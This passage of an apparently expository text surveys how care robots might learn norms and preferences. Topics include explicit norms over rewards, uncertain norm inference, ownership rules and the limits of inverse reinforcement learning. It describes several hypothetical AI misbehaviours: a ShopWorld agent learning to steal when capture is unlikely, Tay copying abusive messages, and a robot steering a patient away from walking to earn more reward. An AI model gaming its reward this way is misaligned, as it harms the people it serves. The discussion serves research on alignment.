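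Malle, Rosen and colleagues tested how closely people tie norms to contexts. They showed 80 online participants pictures of scenes such as a library and a restaurant, and asked what one is supposed to do there or not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, they took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. In a second study, 100 participants judged norms from a list. They recognised more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to a scene, but also accepted about half of those from other scenes. Prescriptions are therefore probably less specific to scenes than the first study suggested, since people asked to name norms leave out those that apply almost everywhere.

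Participants also produced fewer prohibitions, agreed on them less and recognised them more slowly. A robot that gets its norms by asking people may have its largest gaps in what it must not do.

In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought that recognising who is doing what, in which role and where, was beyond existing systems. Researchers can now test whether a robot's planner recognises that a norm applies. *NormAct* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is given a first-person view of a scene and an ordinary goal, and is also expected to follow an unstated norm, such as staying out of a private room. In other versions, the researchers name the general kind of norm or state the exact rule, which helps them distinguish an agent that overlooked the norm from one that could not follow it.

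A norm also needs a strength. A robot that knows only that two norms conflict cannot choose between them, so it must estimate how strongly people demand each one. Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms, and each has gaps:

| Evidence | Example on the ward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sign says "Knock before entering" | Most norms have no sign, and instructions rarely spell out every condition |
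| Patterns of behaviour | Staff lower their voices at night | Obeying a prohibition usually leaves nothing to see, and a shared habit can look like a norm |
| Consequences | A nurse takes a longer route so as not to wake someone | The robot must work out what she gave up and who benefited |
| Approval and disapproval | A nurse scolds a visitor for opening a curtain | People seldom praise ordinary compliance, and seldom scold where everyone behaves well |

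IRL mainly uses the second kind. Without additions, it also cannot learn that a norm applies only to some people. A robot that watched a classroom would conclude that the teacher was breaking the norms, because only she walks around and talks.

### Putting norms above rewards

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid architecture, in which explicit norms limit what a reinforcement learner may do. A simple norm has the form

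C → (¬){O, P, F}{α, φ}

where C is a condition, O, P and F stand for obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and the optional ¬ means "not". The last part is either an action α or a state of affairs φ. "If the patient is asleep, it is forbidden to switch on the main light" concerns an action. "If a patient is in pain, it is obligatory that someone attends to him" concerns a state of affairs, so the robot can fulfil it by calling a nurse, holding his hand or doing something nobody has shown it.

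The robot first finds the actions that best satisfy its norms in each state, and then maximises reward among those actions only. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of nine squares, three by three. A robot must learn to reach either of two goals, in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and reaching one ends the task. The upper-left goal is easier to reach and may carry more reward, but going there is immoral for some reason. They write the norm as

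true → ¬atLocation(agent, upperLeft)

The condition "true" means that the norm always applies.

Suppose the robot starts in the bottom-left corner, each step subtracts 1 point, the left goal is worth 10 points and the right goal is worth 5. The left goal is two steps away, for a total of 10 − 2 = 8. The right goal is four steps away, for a total of 5 − 4 = 1. An ordinary learner goes left. A robot with the norm rules out moves into the upper-left corner before it compares rewards, so it goes right.

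A designer could get the same behaviour with a penalty of more than 7 points for entering the corner. But if someone later raised the left goal to 50 points, the robot would enter the corner again unless the penalty rose above 47. The norm doesn't need adjusting when the rewards change, and a person can read it without knowing any of them.

Arnold and colleagues express norms about time in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules such as "after the patient asks for privacy, always stay outside until he calls". When outcomes are uncertain, planners for LTL rules find the policies most likely to satisfy the rules and use reward only to choose among them.

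Such strict priority can make a robot too cautious. Suppose the robot has a norm against entering the second patient's space uninvited, and its wheels occasionally slip. If delivering water carries a tiny risk of entering that space and staying still carries none, the robot will never deliver the water. Adding an obligation to deliver would give it a reason to move, but the two norms would then conflict, and the robot would need a way to rank them.

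Malle, Rosen and colleagues therefore put efficiency and norms on one scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. "Be efficient" becomes a mild prescription of perhaps 0.3, and the robot tries to keep its total penalty for violations low. For example, suppose it brings medicine to a sleeping patient, "be quiet" has a strength of 0.5, and "announce yourself" has a strength of 0.7. The penalty is 0.5 for announcing itself, which violates "be quiet", and 0.7 for entering silently, which violates "announce yourself". Waiting until the patient wakes violates only "be efficient", for a penalty of 0.3, so the robot waits. It gets no reward for obeying norms, because it could otherwise accumulate endless rewards just by not doing prohibited things, such as crashing into objects.

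If norms have graded strengths, the robot is again adding up estimated numbers, and a bad estimate can make it act wrongly, just as a bad reward can. The remaining advantage of explicit norms is that each number belongs to a norm people can read and dispute.

Researchers are still developing the stricter version. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents a way to give a reward-maximising agent obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The method changes policy improvement, the step in which the agent revises its policy to get more reward, so that the revision takes these norms into account.

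### Learning norms when the context is uncertain

A robot can acquire explicit norms without a programmer writing them. In norm inference, it observes behaviour and learns a readable rule rather than a reward function. Arnold and colleagues suggest using grammatical inference. The robot would study sequences of events that people have accepted or rejected, then build a small state machine that accepts sequences of the acceptable kind and rejects the others. They also point to software that translates spoken instructions into temporal logic.

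A learner must also track how much evidence it has. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach an interval to each norm using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence. The lower end is the support for the norm so far, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. A wide interval means that the learner has little evidence.

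Suppose the agent gives each new answer a tenth of the weight and its existing belief nine tenths. Before it has any evidence on whether talking is permitted in a library, its interval is [0, 1]. If one person says yes, the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. If the next person says no, it becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval narrows with each answer, and its centre moves towards the community's view.

Sarathy and colleagues tested this with two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. One always had its correct location, while the other's location estimate was uncertain near the doorway. Each "observation" was one person's yes-or-no answers about which actions were permitted in a pictured scene.

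| Is it permitted? | People who said yes | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Using a computer in the boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

The first agent's intervals contained the true figures, and it stayed completely uncertain where it had no data. The second agent had narrower intervals for talking and walking in the library, but both were wrong. It had counted what it learned near the doorway as evidence about both rooms, so it had more evidence for each room, but some of it was misleading. Similarly, a robot on a hospital ward could become confident in the wrong norms if it mistook the start of a family visit for a medical round.

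The experiment shows that the method can combine people's judgements, but not that a robot can learn norms by watching people. The researchers gave the agents the list of actions and both contexts, and participants had already judged what was permitted. A robot on a ward would have to infer those judgements from people's behaviour.

### A robot that learned about ownership

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) came closer to this with Baxter, a two-armed robot that handles objects on a table. The robot stores norms as short rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means it must not throw away anything that has an owner. It also keeps a list of permissions for particular objects and an estimate of who owns each one. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, it compares that figure with a threshold set by the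 user before deciding whether to throw the wallet away.

The robot learns a rule by searching for conditions that cover the objects people have told it to leave alone but few of those they have let it handle. People can also state a rule directly. The robot also has to interpret corrections. Suppose it knows not to throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a mug that it thought nobody owned. Either the mug has an owner or another rule forbids throwing it away. The robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with the rules it already has. Otherwise it concludes that the mug probably belongs to someone.

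Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up the second person's blocks, and don't collect red ones. When it knew the owners and received permissions for every block, its rules classified actions with 99.5% accuracy. When ownership was uncertain and it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

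They also counted the robot's mistakes during two tasks, correcting it after each mistake. When it had to throw away everything it was allowed to, it made 6.32 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing, one for each owned block. When it had to collect the blocks, it made 6.30 mistakes, compared with 8.75 without learning. The robot learned quickly from 20 examples, but six mistakes would be a lot if the objects were patients' belongings.

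When the robot had little information, it often learned rules that meant something quite different from the true ones. Explicit rules are easier to correct in such cases because a person can find the wrong rule and replace it with the right one. To correct a learned reward, she would have to supply more examples and hope that the weights changed as she intended.

In a video of the physical robot, a man asks it to discard an object that it believes belongs to someone else, and it refuses and apologises. When he then claims that the object is his alone, the robot throws it away. It followed its ownership norm correctly, but it had no norm about when to believe a claim. The system also could not learn norms about other people's actions, handle norms about time such as those for borrowing, or resolve conflicts between norms.

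### Who supplies the norms and the words

Tan and colleagues' robot could learn a rule about ownership because its designers had given it the term "ownedBy", along with terms for colour and area. If they had left out that term, the robot could have learned only substitutes, such as a rule against touching red objects on the left side of the table. Critics of explicit norms can therefore object that someone must supply the starting norms and vocabulary, which brings back the problem of writing everything down in advance.

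Arnold and colleagues reply that their approach doesn't depend on hand-coded norms any more than reinforcement learning depends on hand-coded rewards, because a robot can learn either. Malle and colleagues want scientists to identify a starting set of norms for a robot's role and community. The robot would then update these norms through instruction, observation and advice. Malle and colleagues admit that some people will teach it badly, but they trust the rest of the community to make up for this.

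Malle, Rosen and colleagues describe how to teach norms to a nurse's assistant robot. Researchers would survey the community, read hospital manuals and nursing materials, and interview the people affected. The robot would then propose plans in text or virtual reality, and people would tell it when it had mistaken the context, missed a norm or given one the wrong strength. This would let people teach prohibitions without anyone having to break them. As of 2020, the researchers had not yet tested the full system.

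This is a good answer to the worry that programmers would have to write every norm, but a weaker one to the problem of limited vocabulary. In the first version of the procedure, people can add norms only about actions the robot already has. If "turn away" isn't among them, nobody can teach the robot to turn away while a patient washes. IRL has the same gap when a designer leaves out a feature, so this problem doesn't favour either approach. Even with the right vocabulary, a robot must judge when a rule's purpose calls for an exception.

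Language models loosen the limit on vocabulary because they can express a norm in ordinary words. But a model that appears to follow a household rule may only be doing what people usually do. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, checks for this by reversing the relevant house rules in 11 episodes. If a model was following the written rule rather than custom, its behaviour should change.

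Learning an unfamiliar norm is harder still. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated communities, each with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm about matters such as which door to use or how to queue. Each agent had 200 steps to watch the others, pursue its own task and write down what it thought the norm was. The researchers made sure that at least one other member of the community broke the norm, and a red cross marked anyone who did. The best model later completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes.

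The models sometimes changed their behaviour after breaking the norm themselves, but they learned little from seeing others break it. They might do better with ordinary ward norms, many of which they already know from training. But a robot that learned like this might have to break a purely local rule itself before learning it, even after watching a nurse scold a visitor for breaking it.

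## The case that neither preferences nor current norms are the right standard

A robot could learn exactly what the people around it want, or which norms they enforce, and still act wrongly, because people sometimes want bad things and enforce bad norms. In 1838, Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) uses the case to show that voting is a poor way to settle moral questions. A robot that had learned its norms from the winning side would have helped keep black men from voting.

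Some critics therefore want to hold robots to a standard other than people's present preferences or norms. Others doubt that robots should make moral judgements at all.

### Learning to steal

Arnold and colleagues use ShopWorld, an imaginary shop in which an agent learns by reinforcement learning, to illustrate the problem. The agent has 50 dollars, and a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. The agent can pick up the trinket, put it down, pay for it or leave. If the agent leaves without paying, the shop catches it with probability p, in which case it loses 100. The agent also loses 0.1 for each step in the shop.

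Ignoring that small waiting cost, its two ways of getting the trinket are worth:

- Buying: 60 − 30 = 30
- Stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing is better whenever p is below 0.3. If the shop catches one thief in ten, for example, stealing is worth 50. The penalty for waiting hardly matters, since one extra step to pay would only raise the threshold to 0.301. The credit a thief still gets for the trinket after being caught matters more. If the shop took the trinket back, stealing would be worth 60 − 160p and would be better only when p was below about 0.19.

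Suppose a second robot watches this thief and uses IRL to infer what the thief values. A reward function that assigns value to trinkets and no weight to paying for them fits the behaviour well. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the second robot will learn to shoplift too.

Showing the robot only customers who pay would not reliably teach it honesty. If the shop catches half of all thieves, stealing is worth only 10, so even a customer who cares nothing about honesty will pay. She behaves just like an honest customer, so both customers' reward functions fit what the robot sees. If the robot learns the indifferent customer's reward function and later works in a shop with no guard, it will steal. To tell the two apart, it would need to watch people who could steal safely but don't.

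The ShopWorld thought experiment deliberately creates the temptation by penalising only getting caught, but people face similar temptations in real life. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that most people cheat a little, so if a robot learns from ordinary conduct, its data will usually include some cheating.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

In a later paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker trace such failures to a gap in logic. "Few people are honest" describes the world, so it does not imply that "dishonesty is ethical", which is a claim about how to act. Observing more dishonest people would not help. Kim and colleagues call this kind of inference the naturalistic fallacy. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of the rule against it, which states that no valid argument leads from purely non-normative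 premises to a relevantly normative conclusion.

A designer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people cheat and whole societies have condoned slavery. In their 2018 paper, they also argue that the premise is self-defeating, since people do not want to have all the values they see in others. For example, a nurse who sometimes skips washing her hands would not want a robot to pick up the habit.

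Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostles everyone on a crowded New York street. Designers could avoid this by having the robot learn only from polite pedestrians, but they would then be relying on an ethical standard of their own, which they should state and defend.

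However, many supporters of preference learning do state their standard. Russell's proposal starts from the premise that a robot should realise human values, and it uses behaviour only as evidence of what those values are, which is not a fallacy. The disagreement is over whether the premise is right, and in particular whether a robot should help people get things they ought not to want.

Kim and colleagues also criticise Arnold and colleagues' hybrid architecture. They argue that, within the limits set by its explicit norms, the robot learns either norms, which repeats the fallacy, or facts, which cannot become obligations. This is a good objection to a robot that is supposed to learn further ethical norms by watching people, but it is weaker against one that learns only how to do its job. If its designers have forbidden it to enter an occupied cubicle without permission, such a robot can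 learn the quickest permitted route to the linen store without drawing any ethical conclusion.

### Testing plans against principles

Kim and colleagues want to "anchor" machines in principles that do not come from observation. For example, an anchored machine would be honest apart from a few well-recognised exceptions, rather than copying the average person's level of honesty.

They test action plans, each consisting of an action and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. An ethical plan must meet at least three conditions:

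- **Generalisation.** The agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way.
- **Utility.** The agent can rationally believe that no available plan that meets the other two conditions would produce more total expected welfare.
- **Autonomy.** The plan does not conflict with another agent's ethical plan, unless that agent has given informed consent.

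All three rest on the idea that if a set of reasons justifies an action for one agent, it justifies the same action for anyone to whom the reasons apply.

Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with taking it. If everyone stole under those conditions, the shop would install security, and she could no longer get away with it. Kim and colleagues write the condition that her plan must meet as

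◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here C₁ means wanting an item on display, C₂ means being able to get away with stealing it, and A means stealing it. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The part beginning with ∀x describes a world in which everyone adopts the plan. In the rest, agent a still has both reasons and steals. The thief cannot rationally believe that both parts could be true together, so her plan is unethical.

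The thief in ShopWorld fails the same way. When the shop catches one thief in ten, the agent steals because stealing is worth 50 and buying only 30. If every customer acted on that reason, the shop would hire guards, and once it caught more than three thieves in ten, the reason would no longer apply.

A robot can still learn from people under this scheme, because the principle only determines which facts matter. Whether shops would respond to widespread theft is an empirical question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. They likewise argue that if ambulance drivers used sirens on every trip, other motorists would start to ignore them, and the sirens would no longer save time. A hospital robot that sounded an urgent alert for every linen delivery would fail for the same reason.

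Popular opinion can also be a relevant fact. In some places, drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, the same move could cause a crash. A self-driving car needs to learn which kind of place it is in, but local approval of the move matters because it affects whether people get hurt.

A plan can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a robot plans to take biscuits from a patient with dementia because he will not notice. The plan might pass the generalisation test, because he would still not notice if every robot did it. But it fails the autonomy test, because he was going to eat the biscuits when he got hungry.

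The autonomy test allows some use of force. Kim and colleagues describe a person who plans to cross the street to catch a bus if no cars are coming. If a bystander pulls her out of the way of a car she has not seen, the bystander respects her plan, because it did not include walking in front of cars.

The method depends heavily on how someone states the agent's reasons. Kim and colleagues require the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, but a policy learned from data contains no such statement. A robot that sounds its alert because "I have a delivery" fails the generalisation test, while one that does so because "I have urgent medicine and the corridor is blocked" may pass. Both reasons might fairly describe the same robot. Kim and colleagues also accept that their conditions may not be sufficient. They do not defend the underlying moral theory in detail, and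 someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the tests.

### Good behaviour by luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a robot that learns all its norms from others is ethical only if it happens to get ethical data. His main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people it talked to. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft took it down the same day. With kinder users, Tay might have seemed decent, but it would have been no better at telling right from wrong.

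Olson does not object to robots learning conventions from people, since people can only find out from one another that they should wear a suit to a meeting. But he thinks a robot's belief that it should not hurt people must not depend on what people tell it. He wants robots to trace the moral norms they learn back to built-in first principles, and calls this the norm grounding problem. If someone tells such a robot that a group of people deserves hatred, it can record that some people believe this without believing it too.

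To check whether a system can do this, he adapts a questionnaire from developmental psychology. Researchers have asked people whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place. Even young children tend to think that permission can change a convention but cannot make it acceptable to hurt someone. Olson's version for machines has three steps:

1. Train the system on actions with correct labels, then ask whether each action is permissible. The system may answer "uncertain".
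2. Train it again with the labels reversed, so that it learns, for instance, that people should hit others with a bat. Add invented exceptions, such as that harming people is fine in a coffee shop.
3. Ask the same questions again. Its answers about conventions should change, and its answers about morality should not.

The researchers also check whether the system can trace its moral answers back to a first principle.

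This would be a good test of how easily people could corrupt a robot, but it would reveal little about whether the robot's principles are right. A robot with a bad first principle could resist the reversed labels just as firmly, and researchers who shared its mistake would give it a perfect score. The researchers must also decide in advance which norms are moral. Olson gives a boy entering a girls' bathroom as an example of a merely conventional offence, but some people would regard it as a moral matter.

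Olson himself raises a similar objection, that built-in principles may be no more than the opinions of the people who encode them, given a higher status than everyone else's. He takes the objection seriously, but replies that very abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook. However, the more abstract a principle is, the fewer cases it settles. "Do not harm people", for example, does not settle whether a robot may wake a patient to give him his medicine. Olson accepts that a system would need a lot of experience to learn what counts as harm.

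### Why preferences may be a poor measure of value

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values that a preference ranking leaves out. A patient may prefer a nurse's help with washing to a robot's because he values her conversation, or because he is afraid that the robot will drop him. A safer robot would remove only the second reason, so a system that knew only his ranking could not predict whether he would change his mind.

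Giving the reward function a feature called "helpful" would not fully solve this, because to judge whether an action helped someone, a robot must work out what she was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a human decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides.

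Sometimes a person cannot weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country with no political freedom. A person may think neither is better, but also not think they are equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher income in the second country would settle the choice, and often it would not. A single reward function cannot represent this, because it must either rank two options or score them the same. A robot that used one might steer the person towards a country before she had decided which was better.

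One traditional reply is that people with such gaps in their preferences are open to exploitation. Suppose a woman has option A and cannot compare B with either A or A−, a slightly worse version of A. She might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than when she started. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, answer that she only needs to refuse any option worse than one she has already turned down. When someone offers her A−, she remembers that she gave up A and keeps B, so she avoids the loss without having to rank every option.

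Expected utility theory is about how to satisfy preferences and does not show which preferences are acceptable. If a visitor wants a robot to neglect the patient in the next bed because of that patient's race, the theory gives no reason to treat that wish differently from a wish for tea. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. A patient who has never had any privacy may stop asking for it, and a robot that learned from his requests would conclude that he did not want it.

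The argument about unacceptable preferences is the strongest objection to preference learning as a source of ethics, because estimating preferences more accurately would not answer it. Engineers could partly answer the other objections with richer models, such as ones that score each value separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think that ordinary reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value for another, such as buying groceries. Choosing between a quiet route and a quick one is probably such a task, but deciding whether to pass on something a patient said in confidence is not.

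### Standards that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A good nurse, for example, considers patients' wishes but does not simply carry them out.

Proponents of this view argue that developers already ask people to apply a standard, without admitting it. When companies train language models on human comparisons, they usually ask people which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and people can judge that without wanting either answer for themselves. The same distinction applies to robots. A patient who is asked "Which handover did you like?" states a preference. If he is asked "Which was the better handover?", he has to apply a standard, and his answer may differ.

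Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should be modeled on the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants and does not assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It may put her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it may refuse to harm others for her. If an owner who liked stealing sent it to ShopWorld, it would therefore have grounds to refuse to steal for her, while a robot that simply shared her reward function would not.

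A designer might try to capture roles by giving the robot a different reward function for each context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a robot that adds up its rewards across contexts has an incentive to bring about the contexts with higher rewards. For example, a robot that earns 5 points an hour for fetching drinks and 2 for helping a patient practise walking has a reason to discourage the patient from walking. They tentatively propose a robot that compares outcomes only within the same sequence of contexts and has no preference between different sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

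They also want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. They draw partly on contractualism, which holds that moral principles are those that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, majority support is not always enough. Most users might enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders might be entitled to a veto. In the shared room, the patient in the second bed might veto a camera that recorded him all day, even if everyone else found it useful.

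Gabriel (2020) takes a similar position in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He thinks the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify "true" moral principles. Kim and colleagues could object that agreement is only another fact about what people accept. A contractualist can reply that agreement counts only when people reach it fairly, and that fairness is already a normative requirement.

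That reply avoids the fallacy, but somebody must then judge whether the process was fair. A patient who depends on staff for every meal may not feel free to reject their plans for the robot. Roles can also carry bad norms. If a ward believes that a good assistant keeps patients quiet, a robot designed for that role will keep them quiet unless they have a real say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim a definitive account of good assistance and leave it to society to decide. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) continues work on the subject and cites research on agency theory, the study of what happens when one party acts on another's behalf.

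### Seven troubles with following norms

Even a robot that learned its community's norms accurately could cause trouble in at least seven ways:

| Trouble | How it might arise on the ward |
|---|---|
| Bias towards one group's norms | The robot asks every visitor to uncover their face, including a Muslim woman who wears a veil |
| Paternalism | Its designers think patients should eat less sugar, so it refuses to bring biscuits |
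| Tyranny of the majority | 51% of patients want the television on all evening, and the other 49% have to put up with it |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Every nurse dislikes the norm of skipping breaks but thinks the others support it |
| Paths of least resistance | Staff believe in treating women doctors equally but still interrupt them out of habit, and the robot learns the habit |
| Outdated norms | The robot keeps offering to shake hands after an outbreak has made everyone stop |
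| Norm change caused by robots | Patients get used to giving the robot curt orders and start speaking to nurses the same way |

Pluralistic ignorance is a particular problem for robots that learn norms, because a norm can have both the prevalence and the demand that Malle and colleagues look for even when most people privately dislike it. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation. A robot that learned from their public behaviour could have picked up a norm that most of them did not want. Enforcing it would have made the norm look even more popular and made it harder for anyone to object.

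Asking people for feedback may not fix this, because they may give the answer they think everyone else would give. Anonymous surveys would probably work better than corrections made in front of colleagues.

Changing norms are also difficult to track. A robot can't tell whether the first nurse to ignore an old rule is being careless or starting a reform. If it waits until nearly everyone has followed her, it will spend months upholding a rule that people are trying to abandon, but if it changes at once, it will break rules they still care about.

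### Whether robots should make moral judgements

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019) argue against building artificial moral agents, machines that make moral decisions for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite them in warning that people could hand over their moral and political autonomy to machines. The problems above give this view some support, since a robot that cannot recognise an unjust norm is a poor choice to enforce norms. The obvious alternative is to give robots narrow tasks and leave moral judgements to staff.

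Arnold and colleagues had already argued that a robot working among people cannot easily stay out of ethics, because people will expect it to account for what it does, even if its designers had modest aims. They therefore find it hard to imagine an ethical system that is not an "explicit ethical agent", the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that reasons with ethical principles.

Arnold and colleagues are right that leaving ethics out of a robot does not make it neutral. When a robot whose only job is to deliver water reaches a patient's bed with the curtain closed, it either goes in or waits. In doing so it will violate or respect the patient's privacy, even if its designers never thought about privacy.

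The robot need not make the moral judgement itself. Staff could give it the rule "stop at a closed curtain and call a nurse", which it could follow without deciding anything about privacy. In ShopWorld, a rule against leaving with unpaid goods would prevent theft even if the shop never caught anyone. People who oppose moral machines can therefore accept explicit norms, as long as humans choose those norms.

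Explicit norms help with some of the seven troubles more than others. Staff can find a biased or outdated rule in a list and delete it, but they can't tell from the list that most of them secretly dislike a rule, or that the robot has made patients ruder. Arnold and colleagues also don't provide a test for norms that a community still accepts but should not. If the robot infers such a norm from behaviour that people approve of, the norm will be easy to read but still unjust. Rejecting it requires a further standard, such as Kim and colleagues' principles or a fair agreement among the people affected.

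Leaving the judgement to staff can also take them away from other patients. At night, one nurse may be covering the whole ward, and a robot that stops at every closed curtain will call her away each time.

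## What actions and failed attempts reveal about what a person wants

If a robot could tell from a patient's behaviour when he would welcome it behind the curtain, it would need to call the nurse less often. But any pattern of behaviour fits many accounts of what a person wants. To choose among them, the robot needs assumptions about how people turn their wants into actions, which it cannot learn by watching people. The problem is worst when someone tries to do something and does not finish.

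### One choice, many preferences

Suppose a patient chooses between two cups every morning and takes the left one 73% of the time. In the noisy-choice model, this fits β = 1 if he values the left cup one point more than the right. It fits β = 10 equally well if he values it 0.1 points more, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. Watching him for more mornings will not show which is correct. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that assuming the wrong β has the same effect as multiplying the person's whole reward function by a constant.

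This is often harmless, since the robot should bring him the left cup either way, but it matters when the robot weighs his preference against something else. If fetching the left cup keeps his neighbour waiting, and the robot counts the delay as a loss of 0.5 points, the trip is worthwhile if he prefers that cup by one point but not if he prefers it by 0.1. The neighbour may also take his own favourite cup 73% of the time, but with steadier hands and a much weaker preference. A robot that assumes the same β for both men will give their preferences equal weight.

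People who never make mistakes reveal even less about what they want. A nurse who always takes the quiet route does not show which of two other routes she would choose if a trolley blocked it. If she sometimes made mistakes, they would reveal this under the noisy-choice model, which assumes that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that if the model is exactly right, a robot that knows how likely she is to take each action in each state will rank all policies in that environment as she would.

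*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls IRL "inherently ill-posed" because of such ambiguity. Much of this ambiguity would do little harm if the robot had the right model of the person, but the greater difficulty is that the robot cannot learn from her behaviour whether its model is right.

### Separating wants from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. It includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

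p(R) = π

The robot sees π and must work out both p and R. Three very different pairs explain a patient who drinks tea every afternoon:

| How he plans | What he wants | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally: he picks what he values most | +1 for drinking tea | Drinks tea |
| Anti-rationally: he picks what he values least | −1 for drinking tea | Drinks tea |
| Indifferently: he does the same whatever he values | 0 for everything | Drinks tea |

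The first explanation looks sensible for tea, but a robot that applied it to everything he does would give +1 to each action, including knocking the cup over, and conclude that he never makes mistakes. The other two explanations are absurd, but they predict his behaviour just as well. Every reward function fits his behaviour if the robot is free to choose the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every state, so observing him further cannot help. Asking him does not solve the problem either, because his answer is also behaviour. An anti-rational person, who acts against his own preferences, would say he liked tea if he hated it.

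The potential loss is large when measured by regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. If the highest possible regret is 100 points, then whatever the robot does, its regret would be at least 50 under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and show why this doesn't help:

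1. Take any pair that explains the behaviour, including the true one. A program that produces the pair needs only a little more code to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward function.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a little more code to produce an absurd pair. For the indifferent planner, it outputs the policy and ignores the reward.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation there is.
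4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes hardly any code, so "he plans badly and hates tea" is about as simple as "he plans well and likes it".

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation happened to have the shortest code.

They also suspect that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their own answers when the questions come in a different order. This is a conjecture, because proving it would require a precise definition of a reasonable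 explanation, which would already solve most of the problem.

An engineer building a care robot would assume from the start that patients are not anti-rational, meaning that they don't consistently act against their own wishes. People assume the same when they judge one another. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions because they state what counts as roughly rational, and they think a few simple ones might be enough for a robot to learn the rest from data. They compare their result to the gap between "is" and "ought", which also underlies Kim, Donaldson and Hooker's objection to learning ethics from behaviour. Accurate prediction does not show that a robot has understood someone, because it could predict every cup of tea a patient drinks and still conclude that the patient wants the opposite of what they really want.

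### How much a wrong model matters

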